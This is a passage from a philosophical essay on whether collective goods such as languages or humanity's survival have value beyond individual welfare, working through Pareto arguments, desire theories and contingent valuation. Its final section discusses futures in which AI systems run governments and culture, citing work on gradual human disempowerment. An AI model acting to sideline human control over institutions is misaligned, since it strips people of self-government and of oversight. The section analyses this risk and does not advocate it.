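2. There is some good, such as money, that everyone wants more of and that we can hand out in amounts as small as we like.
3. Value is continuous in that good, so a small enough change in how much of it people have makes only a small difference to the value of the outcome.

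Holists who prefer the lullaby singer's first world, where people still speak the old language, accept the first assumption. If everyone in the second world then receives a little extra money, each person is better off there than in the first, because they were equally well off in both before. But on their view the first world was better by some margin, and a small enough gift doesn't make up the difference. Holists therefore still have to prefer the first world, although it is now worse for everyone. This violates the Pareto principle, according to which an outcome is better if everyone is better off in it.

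Suppose there are only two people, each with a welfare of 50, and the language is worth 10. The world with the language is worth 110 and the world without it is worth 100. If we raise both people to 54 in the world without the language, its value rises to 108. Both people are 4 points better off there, but that world is still worth less than the one with the language. The two worlds are worth the same if each person has 55 in the world without the language, and that world is worth more only if each has more than 55.

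The proof doesn't depend on adding up welfare this way. A holist could combine welfare and the language by some other formula, which would move the point at which the worlds tie. But if the language adds any value when people are equally well off, and value is continuous, then some gain for everyone will be too small to make up for losing the language.

Individualists can use the same argument. Anyone who accepts both the Pareto principle and continuity has to accept Pareto indifference, and so has to conclude that the lullaby singer's two worlds are equally good. Since the Pareto principle seems more obvious than Pareto indifference, this gives individualists an argument that doesn't rely on their intuition about the two worlds, which holists don't share.

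### An objection that doesn't help holists

Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003), in a comment with the same title, accept the result for any one society but deny that it establishes everything economists mean by "welfarism". In the usual technical sense, welfarism requires the same rule for ranking outcomes whatever the "profile", which is their term for the full set of facts about how good each outcome would be for each member of a society. But someone might rank outcomes by total welfare in most societies and give priority to the worst off in societies that have an ancient language. Within each society, the ranking would depend only on welfare, but the choice of rule would depend on the language. Kaplow and Shavell can exclude this only with further assumptions. One is transitivity, which says that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Another is independence,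 which says roughly that the ranking of two outcomes doesn't depend on facts about other outcomes.

Kaplow and Shavell (2004) reply that the point is correct but irrelevant to their purpose. People who want punishments to fit crimes compare regimes within one society. They prefer a regime where punishments always fit to one where they never do, even if everyone is equally well off under both.

That answer works against holists too. A holist who varied the rule only between societies could never conclude that a village is better with its language than without it when each villager fares equally well either way. The comment corrects the use of a technical term, but it doesn't solve the holists' problem.

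### What each person could lose

If a collective good is worth *V* and we add it to the total welfare of *n* people, it can justify any combined loss smaller than *V*. If everyone shares the loss equally, each person can lose any amount less than *V*/*n*. In the example, *V* is 10 and *n* is 2, so that limit is 5.

With the same 10 points and 300 villagers, each villager could lose up to about 0.03 points. With eight billion people, each could lose little more than a billionth of a point. So if a language has a fixed value, a large population could preserve it with almost no loss to anyone. Doing so would still violate the Pareto principle, but many holists will find that easy to accept.

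This becomes harder to accept if the collective good is worth more. If humanity's survival is worth as much as a billion lives at 50, or 50 billion points, eight billion people could each have to lose up to 6.25 points. The loss per person also doesn't shrink in a larger population if the value of a language grows in proportion to the number of people. If everyone is at 50 and a living language makes an outcome a tenth better, it adds 10 points for our two people and 1,500 for 300 villagers. In both cases, each person could lose up to 5 points.

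These figures are based on total welfare. A holist who instead added 10 points to average welfare would accept a loss of up to 10 points per person, however many people there were.

Regan accused Leopold's land ethic of sacrificing individuals for the biotic community, but here every individual could lose without any other individual gaining.

### Two cottages and a coin

The economist John Harsanyi published an earlier theorem, in 1955, that also excludes collective goods. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain it with very little mathematics. The theorem is about prospects, which are options that give various outcomes various chances of happening. It has two main premises:

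1. Expected utility theory applies both to how good a prospect is for each person and to how good it is overall. We can therefore give outcomes numbers, called utilities, and find the value of a prospect by multiplying each outcome's utility by its probability and adding up the results.
2. If two prospects are equally good for each person, they are equally good overall. This is Pareto indifference applied to prospects.

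Harsanyi concluded that the overall value of an outcome is a weighted sum of its utilities for individuals.

Imagine that Ann and Bob, the last two speakers of a language, live in different cities. Each would gain 10 points by moving to a cottage in their old village, whether or not the other came. The village council can hold either of two lotteries, each decided by a coin toss. In the first, both get a cottage on heads and neither does on tails. In the second, Ann gets one on heads and Bob gets one on tails.

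In both lotteries, Ann and Bob each have an even chance of gaining 10 points, so by the second premise the lotteries are equally good. If we count their gains equally, the lottery that always helps exactly one of them is worth 10. The lottery that helps both or neither is worth half as much as giving them both a cottage. Since this lottery must also be worth 10, giving them both a cottage must be worth 20, the sum of their individual gains.

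Now suppose that if Ann and Bob both moved, they would speak their old language together, though each would have equally good company without the other. A holist might value the revived language at 6. For her, giving them both a cottage is worth 26, so the lottery with an even chance of doing this is worth 13, while the other is still worth 10. She therefore prefers the lottery that might give cottages to both, although Ann and Bob have the same chances in each. The 6 is what Moore called the value of the whole "as a whole", and Harsanyi's theorem implies that it must be zero.

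The holist accepts expected utility theory, which she used to reach 13. She rejects only Pareto indifference, so that premise excludes the language. Pareto indifference doesn't even imply that welfare is good, since Harsanyi's original version of the theorem used only that principle and allowed some people's weights to be zero or negative. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain, such Pareto principles express individualism by leaving out what Harsanyi called "the separate interests of a superindividual state or of impersonal cultural values." An individualist who used the theorem to refute holism would therefore be assuming what she needs to prove. Kaplow and Shavell's argument does better here, because it derives Pareto indifference from a principle that many holists find attractive.

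The economist Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi's theorem doesn't establish utilitarianism, because utility may not rise in proportion to welfare. Suppose utility is the square root of welfare. Two people at 5 then have a total utility of about 4.5, while one person at 10 and another at 0 have only about 3.2, although total welfare is the same. The same benefit would then matter more if it went to someone worse off, as prioritarianism holds. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept Sen's point, but it doesn't help the holist, because neither total utility nor total welfare includes the language.

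Some philosophers accept the Pareto principle for outcomes that are certain but reject it for prospects. An egalitarian might also prefer the lottery that treats Ann and Bob alike, since it never leaves only one of them with a cottage. But a holist needs to reject the principle for certain outcomes too, because comparing the lullaby singer's two worlds involves no chance.

### Blinding the sighted

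The levelling-down objection is a similar complaint about equality. Temkin describes a world in which half the people are blind. If we blinded the others, everyone would be equal and nobody would benefit. Someone who values equality for its own sake apparently must admit that this would make the world better in one respect, a conclusion many people find abominable.

Temkin thinks it is unfair, and therefore bad, that some people are blind and others are not. He admits this implies that blinding everyone would make things better in one respect, but he doesn't think we should do it, because equality isn't all that matters. He points out that other ideals also have terrible implications if we pursue nothing else. Hardly anyone thinks it would be wrong to imprison an innocent man for five minutes if that were the only way to save a million innocent lives, but this doesn't show that justice is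 worthless.

A holist can similarly answer that the survival of a language matters, though usually less than people's welfare. But egalitarians have an advantage, because equality depends only on how well people fare. If each person fares as well in one outcome as in another, the two outcomes can't differ in equality, so an egalitarian can accept Pareto indifference.

An egalitarian can also accept the Pareto principle, if she doesn't give equality too much weight. Suppose a sighted person has a welfare of 80 and a blind person has 40, and we measure an outcome's value by subtracting half the gap between them from their total welfare. The value is then 120 minus 20, or 100. If we blind the sighted person and her welfare falls to 40, the value drops to 80. Each point she loses lowers the total by one point but reduces the deduction for inequality by only half a point, so levelling down never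 makes the outcome better overall. On this formula, an outcome that is better for both people always ranks higher, even if the gap grows.

The holist can't avoid the problem just by giving the language a small weight. Even a language worth only 0.1 can justify a loss of up to 0.05 for each of two people.

Philosophers still disagree about the levelling-down objection. Brown's *Giving Up Levelling Down* (2003) argues that critics of equality haven't analysed what it means for an outcome to be "better in one respect". On his analysis, the objection is just as damaging to prioritarians. Ramsay defends the person-affecting idea behind the objection. He thinks we can explain the value of freedom, autonomy, virtue and rights by how they affect people, but not the value of equality of outcome. Holists can't avoid Kaplow and Shavell's result by taking a side in this dispute, because the result is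 about which outcome is better overall.

### Letting a language break ties

The legal scholar Howard Chang, who co-wrote the 2003 comment, had already argued in *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian* (2000) that we can care about fairness and still respect the Pareto principle if we give up continuity. We can rank outcomes by welfare and use fairness only to break ties.

A holist could treat languages in the same way. If two worlds each had two people with a welfare of 50, she would prefer the world with the language. But if we raised both people in the other world to 50.001, she would have to prefer that one. If she ranks outcomes by total welfare, even a tiny gain for one person, such as a slightly nicer cup of tea, could outweigh every language on Earth.

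This may satisfy someone who only wants to be able to prefer one of the lullaby singer's worlds. It is much less useful to someone who wants to spend public money on languages, because exact ties in welfare are very rare. That person could give languages a larger role by arguing that many comparisons of welfare are imprecise. If a policy helped some people and harmed others, and neither outcome clearly contained more welfare, the effect on a language might decide which was better. But a language would still never override a gain for everyone.

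### When a third option matters

Chang has a more ambitious proposal. We first find the outcome that is best by our standard of fairness, and abandon it only for an outcome that everyone prefers. A holist can borrow this method, using total welfare plus the value of the language as her standard. Suppose a brother and sister can stay in their village, where they would keep their language alive, or move together to the next valley or to the city:

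| Outcome | Sister's welfare | Brother's welfare | Language survives | Total, counting the language as 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the village | 50 | 50 | Yes | 110 |
| Move to the valley | 52 | 56 | No | 108 |
| Move to the city | 62 | 47 | No | 109 |

The holist starts with staying in the village because it has the highest total. The valley ranks above staying because it is better for both of them, and the city ranks below because it is worse for the brother.

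If a flood makes it impossible to stay, the holist has to start with the city, which has the higher of the two remaining totals. The valley isn't better for both of them, since the sister would lose 10 points, so the city now ranks first. The flood has reversed the order of the valley and the city without changing anything about either place.

This violates independence, and Kaplow and Shavell call such violations absurd. Chang replies that the violations make sense if people have a right to a fair outcome that they can waive. Whether you would waive the right depends on what you would get by insisting on it, so an option that nobody chooses can still matter.

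Kaplow and Shavell also object that, on Chang's view, the tiniest saving in administrative costs could outweigh any amount of unfairness. Chang answers that this happens only when everyone prefers the saving and so would agree to give up their claim to fairness. This answer is reasonable for fairness, which we usually owe to particular people, but less convincing for a language whose survival benefits nobody. If the language has impersonal value, it isn't clear why the brother and sister's agreement should cancel it, any more than an agreement between two museum visitors would make a painting worthless.

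### Counting only while people flourish

Temkin mentions egalitarians who think that equality has intrinsic value only in some circumstances. They could say that it has no value in a world where everyone is blind but still matters elsewhere. Similarly, a holist might count a language only while the people concerned live reasonably well.

Suppose a language is worth 10 if everyone has a welfare of at least 40, and nothing otherwise. Its value can then never justify keeping people at 30 when they could be at 31. This condition removes some of the most disturbing examples, in which a culture flourishes while its members are miserable.

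It doesn't rule out the original example, though, because people at 50 and 54 are all above the minimum. Conditional holists can still prefer an outcome that is worse for everyone, as long as nobody in it falls below that minimum.

The line also makes the total drop suddenly. If two people are at exactly 40 and have a language, the total is 90. If one of them falls to 39.9, the total is 79.9, so a headache could wipe out the language's entire value. A holist could avoid the sudden drop by having the value rise gradually, from nothing at 40 to the full 10 points at 50. But that would restore continuity, and Kaplow and Shavell's proof would apply again above 40.

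### Better for people or preferred by them

Kaplow and Shavell treat a person's well-being as the satisfaction of his or her preferences, in a very broad sense. When they call an outcome worse for everyone, they mean that everyone prefers the alternative. On other theories of welfare, people may prefer an outcome that is worse for them, so we need to distinguish the Pareto principle that an outcome is better if everyone is better off in it from the principle that it is better if everyone prefers it.

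Suppose our two speakers would each have a welfare of 54 without their language and 50 with it, but both would rather keep it. The Pareto principle for welfare implies that giving up the language is better, while the Pareto principle for preferences implies that keeping it is. A holist who wants to keep it violates only the principle for welfare, and the two people whose welfare would be lower agree with her. An individualist who insists on maximizing their welfare would have to overrule them both.

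The holist's position is more uncomfortable when people don't want to make the sacrifice, like the villagers who happily took up the language of the next valley. If they are both better off and better pleased without their old language, a holist who still prefers the outcome in which they keep it violates both principles. (If we count a person's wish for a language to survive as part of that person's welfare, the speakers at 50 may not be worse off after all.)

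### Giving up the Pareto principle

A holist who wants languages to do more than break ties may reject the Pareto principle. Kaplow and Shavell quote the economist Kotaro Suzumura, who wrote that their article poses a "devastating question" for all values other than welfare. Taggart (2016), in *Fairness Versus Welfare*, disagrees. He accepts that the argument is logically valid, but thinks it provides no independent reason to believe any part of welfare economics, including welfarism.

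Taggart is right that the proof need not trouble a committed holist. Someone who already believes that a language is worth 10 points whether or not it benefits anyone should expect it to outweigh some small benefits, including small benefits to everyone. But many people are unsure whether languages have this kind of value and quite sure that it is better for everyone to be better off. The proof gives them a reason, perhaps a new one, to doubt holism.

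A holist who rejects the Pareto principle need not believe that anyone may impose the outcomes she considers better. Temkin notes that an egalitarian could similarly say that blinding people is wrong even if it would improve the outcome. And Kaplow and Shavell themselves recognise that in practice one legal rule will rarely make everyone better off than another. When a government decides whether to fund schools in a minority language, some people usually gain and others lose, so the Pareto principle doesn't settle what it should do.

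The result therefore doesn't refute holism, but it shows that valuing a language for its own sake can mean accepting losses for everyone. Holists can use the same arithmetic to work out how much they value a language. Someone who thinks that 300 villagers could each lose up to 0.1 points for a language that benefits none of them values it at 30 points. If she thinks the language could never justify even a small loss to all of them, she can use it at most to break ties, unless she gives up independence, as Chang does.

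## Counting people's preferences about humanity's fate

Individualists have a simple way to give a language's survival some weight while keeping the Pareto principle. Many people want their language, tigers and humanity to outlive them. If it is good for people to get what they want, then losing these things is bad for everyone who wanted them to survive, and the total of people's welfare already includes that loss.

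The sums could be large. *Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires* (Lukas 2010) defends the simplest theory of this kind. A satisfied desire is good for you by an amount equal to its intensity, a frustrated desire is bad for you by the same amount, and your well-being is the total. So if eight billion people each want humanity to survive with an intensity of 3, its survival leaves each of them 6 points better off than its extinction would, or 48 billion points in all. A holist who thought humanity's survival was worth a billion lives at 50 would add only slightly more, yet the individualist hasn't claimed that humanity has any value of its own.

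### The stranger on the train

The reply works only if desires about such distant matters affect our welfare. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, imagines meeting a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease. He strongly wants the stranger to recover, but they never meet again, and he never learns that the stranger was later cured. On Lukas's theory, the cure makes Parfit's life go better. Parfit finds this implausible and rejects the theory. Philosophers call the case "the stranger on the train", though the train comes from an earlier chapter of the book (Heathwood 2020, *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*).

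The cure seems to do Parfit no good, and not only because he never hears about it. Barrett (2025), in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, points out that the case is just as puzzling if he does hear about it and has wanted the recovery all along. He would be pleased, and the pleasure might be good for him, but it is still hard to believe that the cure itself is.

Lukas wants people in the 29th century to flourish. He also has odder desires, such as that the number of atoms in the universe be prime and that Napoleon's favourite colour was blue. He accepts that satisfying any of these desires would be good for him. He thinks we should tolerate these results because the theory's breadth is also what makes it attractive. It explains why things go badly for Thomas Nagel's deceived businessman, who is in much the same position as Nozick's deceived husband, and for Judy, a character Lukas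 borrows from Joel Feinberg. Judy spends thirty years building an institution that collapses in disgrace a month before she dies, and her friends hide the truth from her.

The claim that Judy's life went worse is much easier to believe than the claim that the quality of Lukas's life depends on Napoleon's taste in colours. This is a problem for the individualist, because most people's wishes about the distant future look more like the wish about the stranger than like Judy's ambition. If you don't think the stranger's cure benefits you, you should also doubt that people flourishing eight centuries after your death makes you better off now.

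### Which desires are about your own life

Many desire theorists therefore count only some desires. In 1980 Mark Overvold proposed counting only desires for things that can happen at a given time only if you exist at that time. You can't win a race or enjoy a meal without existing, but a stranger can recover without you, and a language or a species can survive without you, so Overvold's rule excludes the wish that humanity survive. The rule also applies to events during your lifetime, so it excludes your wish that people in another country go on speaking their language this year.

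The rule also seems to give wrong results in ordinary cases. Heathwood mentions a fan who badly wants her team to win. Its victory seems good for her, but the rule excludes it because the team could win even if she didn't exist. Barrett adds that the rule counts too many desires. You can't do your duty unless you exist, so the rule implies that if you most want to do your duty, doing it benefits you even when it requires a terrible sacrifice.

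Parfit counts only desires about one's own life, and calls this the Success Theory. He imagines being an exile who can't communicate with his children. If an avalanche killed one of them and he never heard of it, he says, this wouldn't be bad for him, although he wanted the child to live. But if he had worked hard to bring his children up well, and their lives went badly partly because of his mistakes, he would have failed at one of the things he cared about most. His own life would then have gone worse, even if he never knew.

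Parfit also argues that a desire for your civilization to last does not become a desire about your own life when you rephrase it as wanting to live the life of someone whose civilization lasts. When Parfit cuts his cheek while shaving, it becomes true that Confucius lived on a planet where someone later cut a cheek, but nothing has happened to Confucius.

On the Success Theory, humanity's fate can affect the welfare of people who work for its survival. An astronomer who spends her career looking for dangerous asteroids has a worse life if one that she overlooked destroys civilization after her death. It is less clear whether her life is worse if a plague destroys it instead, since her search for asteroids went well. Billions of other people would like humanity to survive but have never done anything about it. The Success Theory treats their wish like the exile's wish that his child be safe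 from avalanches, so whether it is fulfilled doesn't affect their welfare.

James Griffin had the same worry, and complained in *Well-Being* (1986) that our desires extend far beyond anything that could plausibly affect our own welfare. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi reads Griffin, Parfit and Thomas Scanlon as proposing that a desire counts only if it concerns conditions that significantly affect one's own life. He understands this rule to include the welfare of family and close friends but exclude the distant future and remote parts of the universe, though Parfit's example of the exile includes less of the family's welfare than this suggests. Harsanyi calls the rule sensible but isn't sure we need it, because a sensible person will give such distant matters very low priority anyway.

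Other philosophers restrict how a desire must be satisfied for you to benefit. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* argues that you benefit only if you want something and are aware of it. On this view, someone who died in 1900 confident that her language would last forever loses nothing when it dies out.

So the individualist faces a dilemma. A narrow restriction gives the right answer about the stranger but leaves out most people's wishes about humanity. A broad theory includes those wishes, but then your welfare depends on what happens centuries from now to people you know nothing about. (This isn't the top-down dependence that Wiland describes, because you would benefit from getting what you wanted, not from belonging to something that fares well.)

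Barrett has a newer proposal that may escape both problems. He thinks a desire has both an object, which is what we want, and a target, which is the person for whose sake we want it. A father may want his daughter to win a prize for her sake, or for his own. Barrett suggests that something is good for you to the extent that you want it for your own sake. You presumably want the stranger to recover for the stranger's sake, so the cure doesn't benefit you. But parents often want their children to be safe partly for the parents' own sake, so the parents can benefit when things go well for the children.

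This gives a sensible result for some speakers of an old language. A woman who says "I couldn't bear it if our language died" may want it to live partly for her own sake, and then its death harms her. But Barrett also recognises desires that have no target, such as a wish that there be beauty in the world. Someone who believes that humanity matters in itself may well want it to survive in this way, for nobody's sake. On Barrett's view, that desire contributes nothing to that person's welfare. So the individualist's reply works for people who are personally attached to a language or to humanity, but not for those who share the holist's belief.

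### Wanting something because it matters

Even if such wishes affect welfare, they may not explain what the people who have them are worried about. If you ask a conservationist why he wants condors to survive, he will probably say that they are magnificent, not that he wants them to survive. He thinks he wants this because condors are already valuable. An individualist who says that condors matter because the conservationist wants them to survive seems to have the explanation backwards.

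Philosophers also disagree in simpler cases about whether things are good because we want them or we want them because they are good. Some people who take certain painkillers report that they still have the same sensation but no longer mind it. As Heathwood explains, Parfit takes this to suggest that pain is bad because we dislike it, and not the reverse. Harsanyi similarly argues, against Scanlon, that friendship is valuable to us because we have a basic desire for it, and that it would have no intrinsic value for solitary creatures who disliked company.

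Harsanyi's view is plausible about what is good for us, but the conservationist isn't claiming that condors are good for him. If he were given something else he wanted just as much, he might agree that their extinction left him no worse off and still think it a terrible loss. The equal-welfare comparison already counts wishes like his, since it compensates everyone who wanted the language to survive. Pointing to such wishes therefore can't answer a holist who still prefers the world with the language.

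The individualist can reply that a person may be mistaken about why something matters and still be worse off without it. If vandals wreck a shrine, they harm the people who love it, whether or not a god lives there. This is right, but the harm may depend on the mistake. Harsanyi wants to count informed preferences, the ones we would have if we knew all the relevant facts. He has factual errors in mind, so a wish that rests on a belief about value could still count. But if the individualist convinced the conservationist that nothing has value apart from what it does for individuals, the conservationist might stop caring about condors as a species. That would remove part of the loss the individualist hoped to count. Attachments are less vulnerable to such arguments. A football fan doesn't need to believe that the universe is better when her team wins, and someone may love an old language in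 the same way.

Counting such convictions also puts the individualist in an odd position when she gives advice. If a government asks whether humanity's survival has value beyond the lives in it, she says no, but still gives survival extra weight because many voters think it does. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, says a utilitarian who does this becomes partly a political pollster. He quotes Brian Barry, who thought it would be eccentric for a utilitarian to factor Barry's judgement into her own. Chang accepts that she doesn't contradict herself, since she can think a belief is false and still want to satisfy the people who hold it.

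### Giving some causes extra weight

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gives a different reason for leaving such wishes out. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he distinguishes personal preferences, about the goods or opportunities you enjoy yourself, from external preferences, about what other people get. A white applicant to a segregated law school might support segregation because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he despises black people, which is an external one. Dworkin thinks utilitarianism appeals to us because it gives everyone's wishes the same weight. But if we count external preferences, what you get depends partly on how much other people like you or your way of life.

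This can happen without any contempt. Suppose two minorities of 300 people each want a school in their own language, and the budget will pay for only one. Each speaker would gain 10 points from a school, so either school would produce 3,000 points. A million people in the capital find the first language beautiful and are indifferent to the second. If keeping the first language alive is worth 0.01 points to each of them, that adds 10,000 points, and the first minority gets the school. Each member of the second minority would have to gain more than 43 points for their school to be chosen instead. Conservationists face the same problem when people donate to protect pandas but not beetles.

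Dworkin said that including external preferences is double counting. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that leaving them out is undercounting, because it ignores something people want. Chang agrees with Hart that calling it "double counting" doesn't resolve the question, since the phrase applies only if we have already decided that these preferences shouldn't count. But Chang still thinks we should exclude them, because a utilitarian who cares equally about everyone has no reason to satisfy wishes that favour some people over others.

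A wish that humanity survive doesn't obviously favour anyone. C. Edwin Baker, whom Chang cites, would exclude only preferences that deny people's equal worth. His rule would count the wishes of the conservationist and the woman who loves her language. But it would also count the wishes of the million people in the capital, since they don't think speakers of the second language are worth less.

A complete ban has strange results too. Some people recycle because of their moral convictions, and Chang notes that if those convictions don't count, a planner has a reason to stop them from recycling, since it would only waste their time. He therefore counts moral beliefs only as far as they shape what people want for their own lives. On his view, a mother's wish to speak the old language at home counts, but her wish that strangers go on speaking it doesn't.

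Chang reports that Harsanyi once counted altruistic preferences while excluding sadism, envy and malice, but later agreed with Dworkin that all external preferences should be excluded. In his 1992 paper, Harsanyi says that even if we include wishes about the distant future in each person's own utility, we should certainly exclude them when working out what is best for society. On this view, the individualist could still say that extinction is bad for people who wanted humanity to survive, but couldn't use this as a reason for a government to prevent it.

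### When people stop caring

Preferences also change, and on Lukas's theory changing them can leave people better off than satisfying them. A villager has a welfare of 50 from everything else in her life and wants her language to survive with an intensity of 10. Her welfare is 60 if the language survives, 40 if it dies, and 50 if it dies and she no longer cares. If saving the language would lower each villager's welfare by 15, saving it would leave her at 45, so on this theory it is better to let the language die and help her stop caring.

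Heathwood describes a similar choice for one person. A billionaire offers you a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to you, and you can never go back to your old life. The offer includes a drug that will slowly make you want the new life and stop missing the old one. You would end up with far more of what you wanted. Heathwood suspects that hardly anyone with a decent life would consider the offer.

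We could explain this by judging both lives by the desires you have now. In the same way, we could let the villagers' present attachment count against a future in which they don't miss their language. But Parfit shows that this method leads to contradictions. You stay home to read *King Lear* instead of going to a party, and you are glad all evening that you did. If you had gone to the party, you would have been just as glad of that. Judged by the desires you actually have, whichever you choose is better, so each would have been better than the other. Parfit therefore also counts the desires you would have had in the other case. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* concludes that what matters is how you feel about a life while you are leading it. On this view, a population that has stopped caring about its language has no grounds for complaint.

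Some desire theorists try to limit the effect of such changes. Parfit prefers to count only desires about one's life as a whole, which could include a woman's desire for a life in which nobody drugs her into forgetting her people. Mariqueo-Russell argues that how much a desire affects your welfare should depend on its average strength and how long you hold it, so that a lifelong attachment matters more than a passing enthusiasm. Both revisions are reasonable, and Parfit's may explain what is wrong with the billionaire's drug. But neither shows that people who never cared have lost anything. If each generation grows up caring a little less about humanity's future than its parents did, and the last generation is content to be the last, the individualist has to look for a loss in something other than people's desires.

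### The wishes of the dead

Earlier generations did care, so perhaps the last generation harms them. Parfit argues that people who accept the Success Theory should count some wishes of the dead. They already think that the exile's life goes worse when his children fail because of him, even though he never finds out. If the children fail only after he dies, the only difference is that he can't find out, and Success Theorists already agree that his not knowing doesn't matter.

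He overlooks another difference: the living exile still wants his children to do well, while a dead man wants nothing. Barrett notes that some people think a desire can benefit you only if you still have it when it is satisfied. He leans towards this view, although his theory allows either answer.

Lukas can avoid the difficulty about timing. On his theory, his present wish that people flourish in the 29th century is satisfied or frustrated now, depending on what will happen then, even though nobody can yet know which. Likewise, a woman who died in 1750 hoping her descendants would keep her language was already worse off during her life if they were going to give it up in 1950. On this view the harm falls on her while she is alive, though it may seem odd that an event so much later could settle how well her life was going.

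The dead also far outnumber the living, and many of them wanted their descendants to worship particular gods, obey their fathers and marry within the group. If we count all their wishes, the living may have to run their lives to please people who will never know. Parfit's restriction to preferences about one's own life would exclude most of these wishes, since they were about how others should live. But it would also exclude their wishes about humanity's survival, except those of people who worked for it.

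### What people say they would pay

Economists have tried to count preferences of this kind. In "Conservation Reconsidered" (1967), John Krutilla argued that markets undervalue wilderness because many people are glad it exists but never plan to visit, including some who would hate to be there. Economists call this existence value. People don't reveal it through what they buy, so economists usually measure it by asking what they would pay to preserve the wilderness, a method called contingent valuation.

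The best-known example followed the wreck of the *Exxon Valdez*, a tanker that spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989. The state hired a team led by Richard Carson, who interviewed 1,043 people across the United States. The interviewers described a plan to escort tankers to prevent a similar spill over the next ten years, and asked people whether they would vote for it if it cost their household a one-time tax, which ranged from $10 to $120. The median amount people were willing to pay was about $31. Multiplied by about 91 million households, this gave $2.8 billion, although most of those households would never see that coast. Exxon settled the governments' civil claims for $900 million before the team reported in 1992, so no court had to decide whether the company owed $2.8 billion.

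Exxon paid for research that cast doubt on whether such surveys measure how much people value what they are asked about. William Desvousges and his colleagues asked shoppers in Atlanta what they would pay to cover oil ponds with nets to keep migrating birds from landing in them and dying. They told one group that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000, and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. If these figures measured how much people valued the birds, each bird in the first group would be worth about ninety times as much as each bird in the third. Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch suggested in 1992 that people in such surveys are really buying the satisfaction of supporting a good cause. That satisfaction may be good for them, but they could get it from many other causes.

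Defenders of the method have some good answers. Michael Hanemann pointed out in 1994 that the shoppers had also read that the birds were "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" or "about 2%" of the population, which makes the three numbers sound much more alike. He added that in most other surveys that tested the point, people would pay more to save more. A government panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow concluded in 1993 that careful surveys could give courts a reasonable place to start. It recommended personal interviews and a yes-or-no vote on a stated price, both of which Carson's team had used.

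The bird study is a reason to doubt surveys that put a dollar value on humanity's survival, though it doesn't show that all willingness-to-pay surveys are worthless. A person who is unsure whether 200,000 birds are worth more than 2,000 is unlikely to have a settled price for a million years of history. What people can pay also depends on their income, so a survey in dollars can give a banker's mild wish for humanity's survival more weight than a farm worker's passionate one.

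### Consumers and citizens

The philosopher Mark Sagoff objects to these surveys even when people answer them consistently. In a 1981 essay, and later in *The Economy of the Earth* (1988), he describes asking his students about a ski resort that Disney wanted to build in Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Many said they would enjoy going to the resort, and few wanted to hike in the wilderness as it was. But almost all thought the government shouldn't let Disney build it.

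Sagoff explains this by saying that as consumers we think about what we want for ourselves, and as citizens we think about what our community should do. He thinks economists are wrong to ask citizens what they would pay to get their way, because a citizen's view is a judgement that others can discuss and criticise. A juror who thinks the defendant is innocent should explain why, and it would be absurd to ask how much an acquittal is worth to her.

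Hanemann, whom Chang quotes, thinks economists should not concern themselves with why people want something. Catholics used to eat fish out of duty, and economists still counted them when estimating the demand for fish. This works for predicting how much fish people will buy, but nobody concludes from it that each Catholic who ate fish on a Friday was better off by the amount he paid.

Citizens also have to decide how much to spend, since money for escort ships can't go to hospitals. Sagoff can accept this, and a survey may help a government find out what people would support. His distinction doesn't make his students holists, because they may have opposed the resort for the sake of the people and animals that would use the valley. But it does affect what an individualist can learn from a survey. If the people Carson's team interviewed answered as citizens, $31 is the price at which about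 half of them would have voted for the escort ships, and it doesn't measure how much better off the ships would have made them.

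## Whether an AI-built future loses something if everyone fares equally well

Suppose a government asks its citizens whether to hand over its ministries, courts and schools to AI systems that would leave every citizen as well off as before. They would have no reason to object as consumers, in Sagoff's sense of people pursuing their own interests, but many would still vote no as citizens. Some of them might say that humanity would lose something even if no individual did.

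### Two futures with the same people

To test that claim, we can compare two futures. In the first, people elect governments, judge one another in court, teach their children and write most of the songs they sing. In the second, AI systems draft the laws, decide the cases, run the farms and compose nearly all the music. We have to stipulate that the same people live in both futures and that each has the same welfare in both. In reality, such different societies would soon contain different people, as happened with the two energy policies. We should also suppose that the AI systems have no welfare, since their welfare might otherwise make the second future better.

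Mira's welfare is 70 in both futures. In the first, she is a schoolteacher and sits on her town council. In the second, AI tutors do the teaching and the council decides nothing, but she is healthier and sees more of her friends.

The futures may differ in whether people govern themselves, keep up their languages and practices, and go on making their own culture. A future could have some of these without the others. AI tutors might teach every child in Mira's town the town's old dialect although nobody there has a say in how the town is run. Or people might keep real power over their governments but sing only songs that machines have written.

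### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* how something like the second future could arise without any AI system seizing power. They think institutions serve us partly because we vote and choose what to buy, but also because they can't run without us. A customer has money to buy coffee mainly because someone needs her work. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A state that lives on oil revenue can give its citizens less attention, and a state that lived on taxes from AI companies might do the same.

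They make a similar argument about culture. Until now, customs and ideas have needed people to carry them, so a custom that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. Many harmful customs survived anyway, but the damage they could do was limited. If AI systems can create stories and beliefs and pass them on to each other, a culture could become much worse for people and still spread.

Most of the dangers the paper describes are dangers to individuals. In what Kulveit and colleagues call absolute disempowerment, people might be unable to afford land or food because AI-run businesses outbid them, or might live under a state that no longer has to fear a revolt. Objecting to these outcomes doesn't require holism. In relative disempowerment, people stay prosperous while their share of influence shrinks. The paper compares this with many Indigenous cultures in North America, which are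 in some ways livelier than ever, with more elaborate art and closer ties between tribes, but remain marginal within modern states.

The paper gives two different accounts of what would be bad about relative disempowerment. On culture, Kulveit and colleagues say that it isn't obviously bad in itself, but that people would find it harder to correct course if harmful ideologies or addictive entertainment spread. This is again a prediction about harm to individuals. On the economy, they say that humanity would lose an enormous amount of potential even if quality of life never fell below today's level, because people could no longer direct resources towards ends they had chosen.

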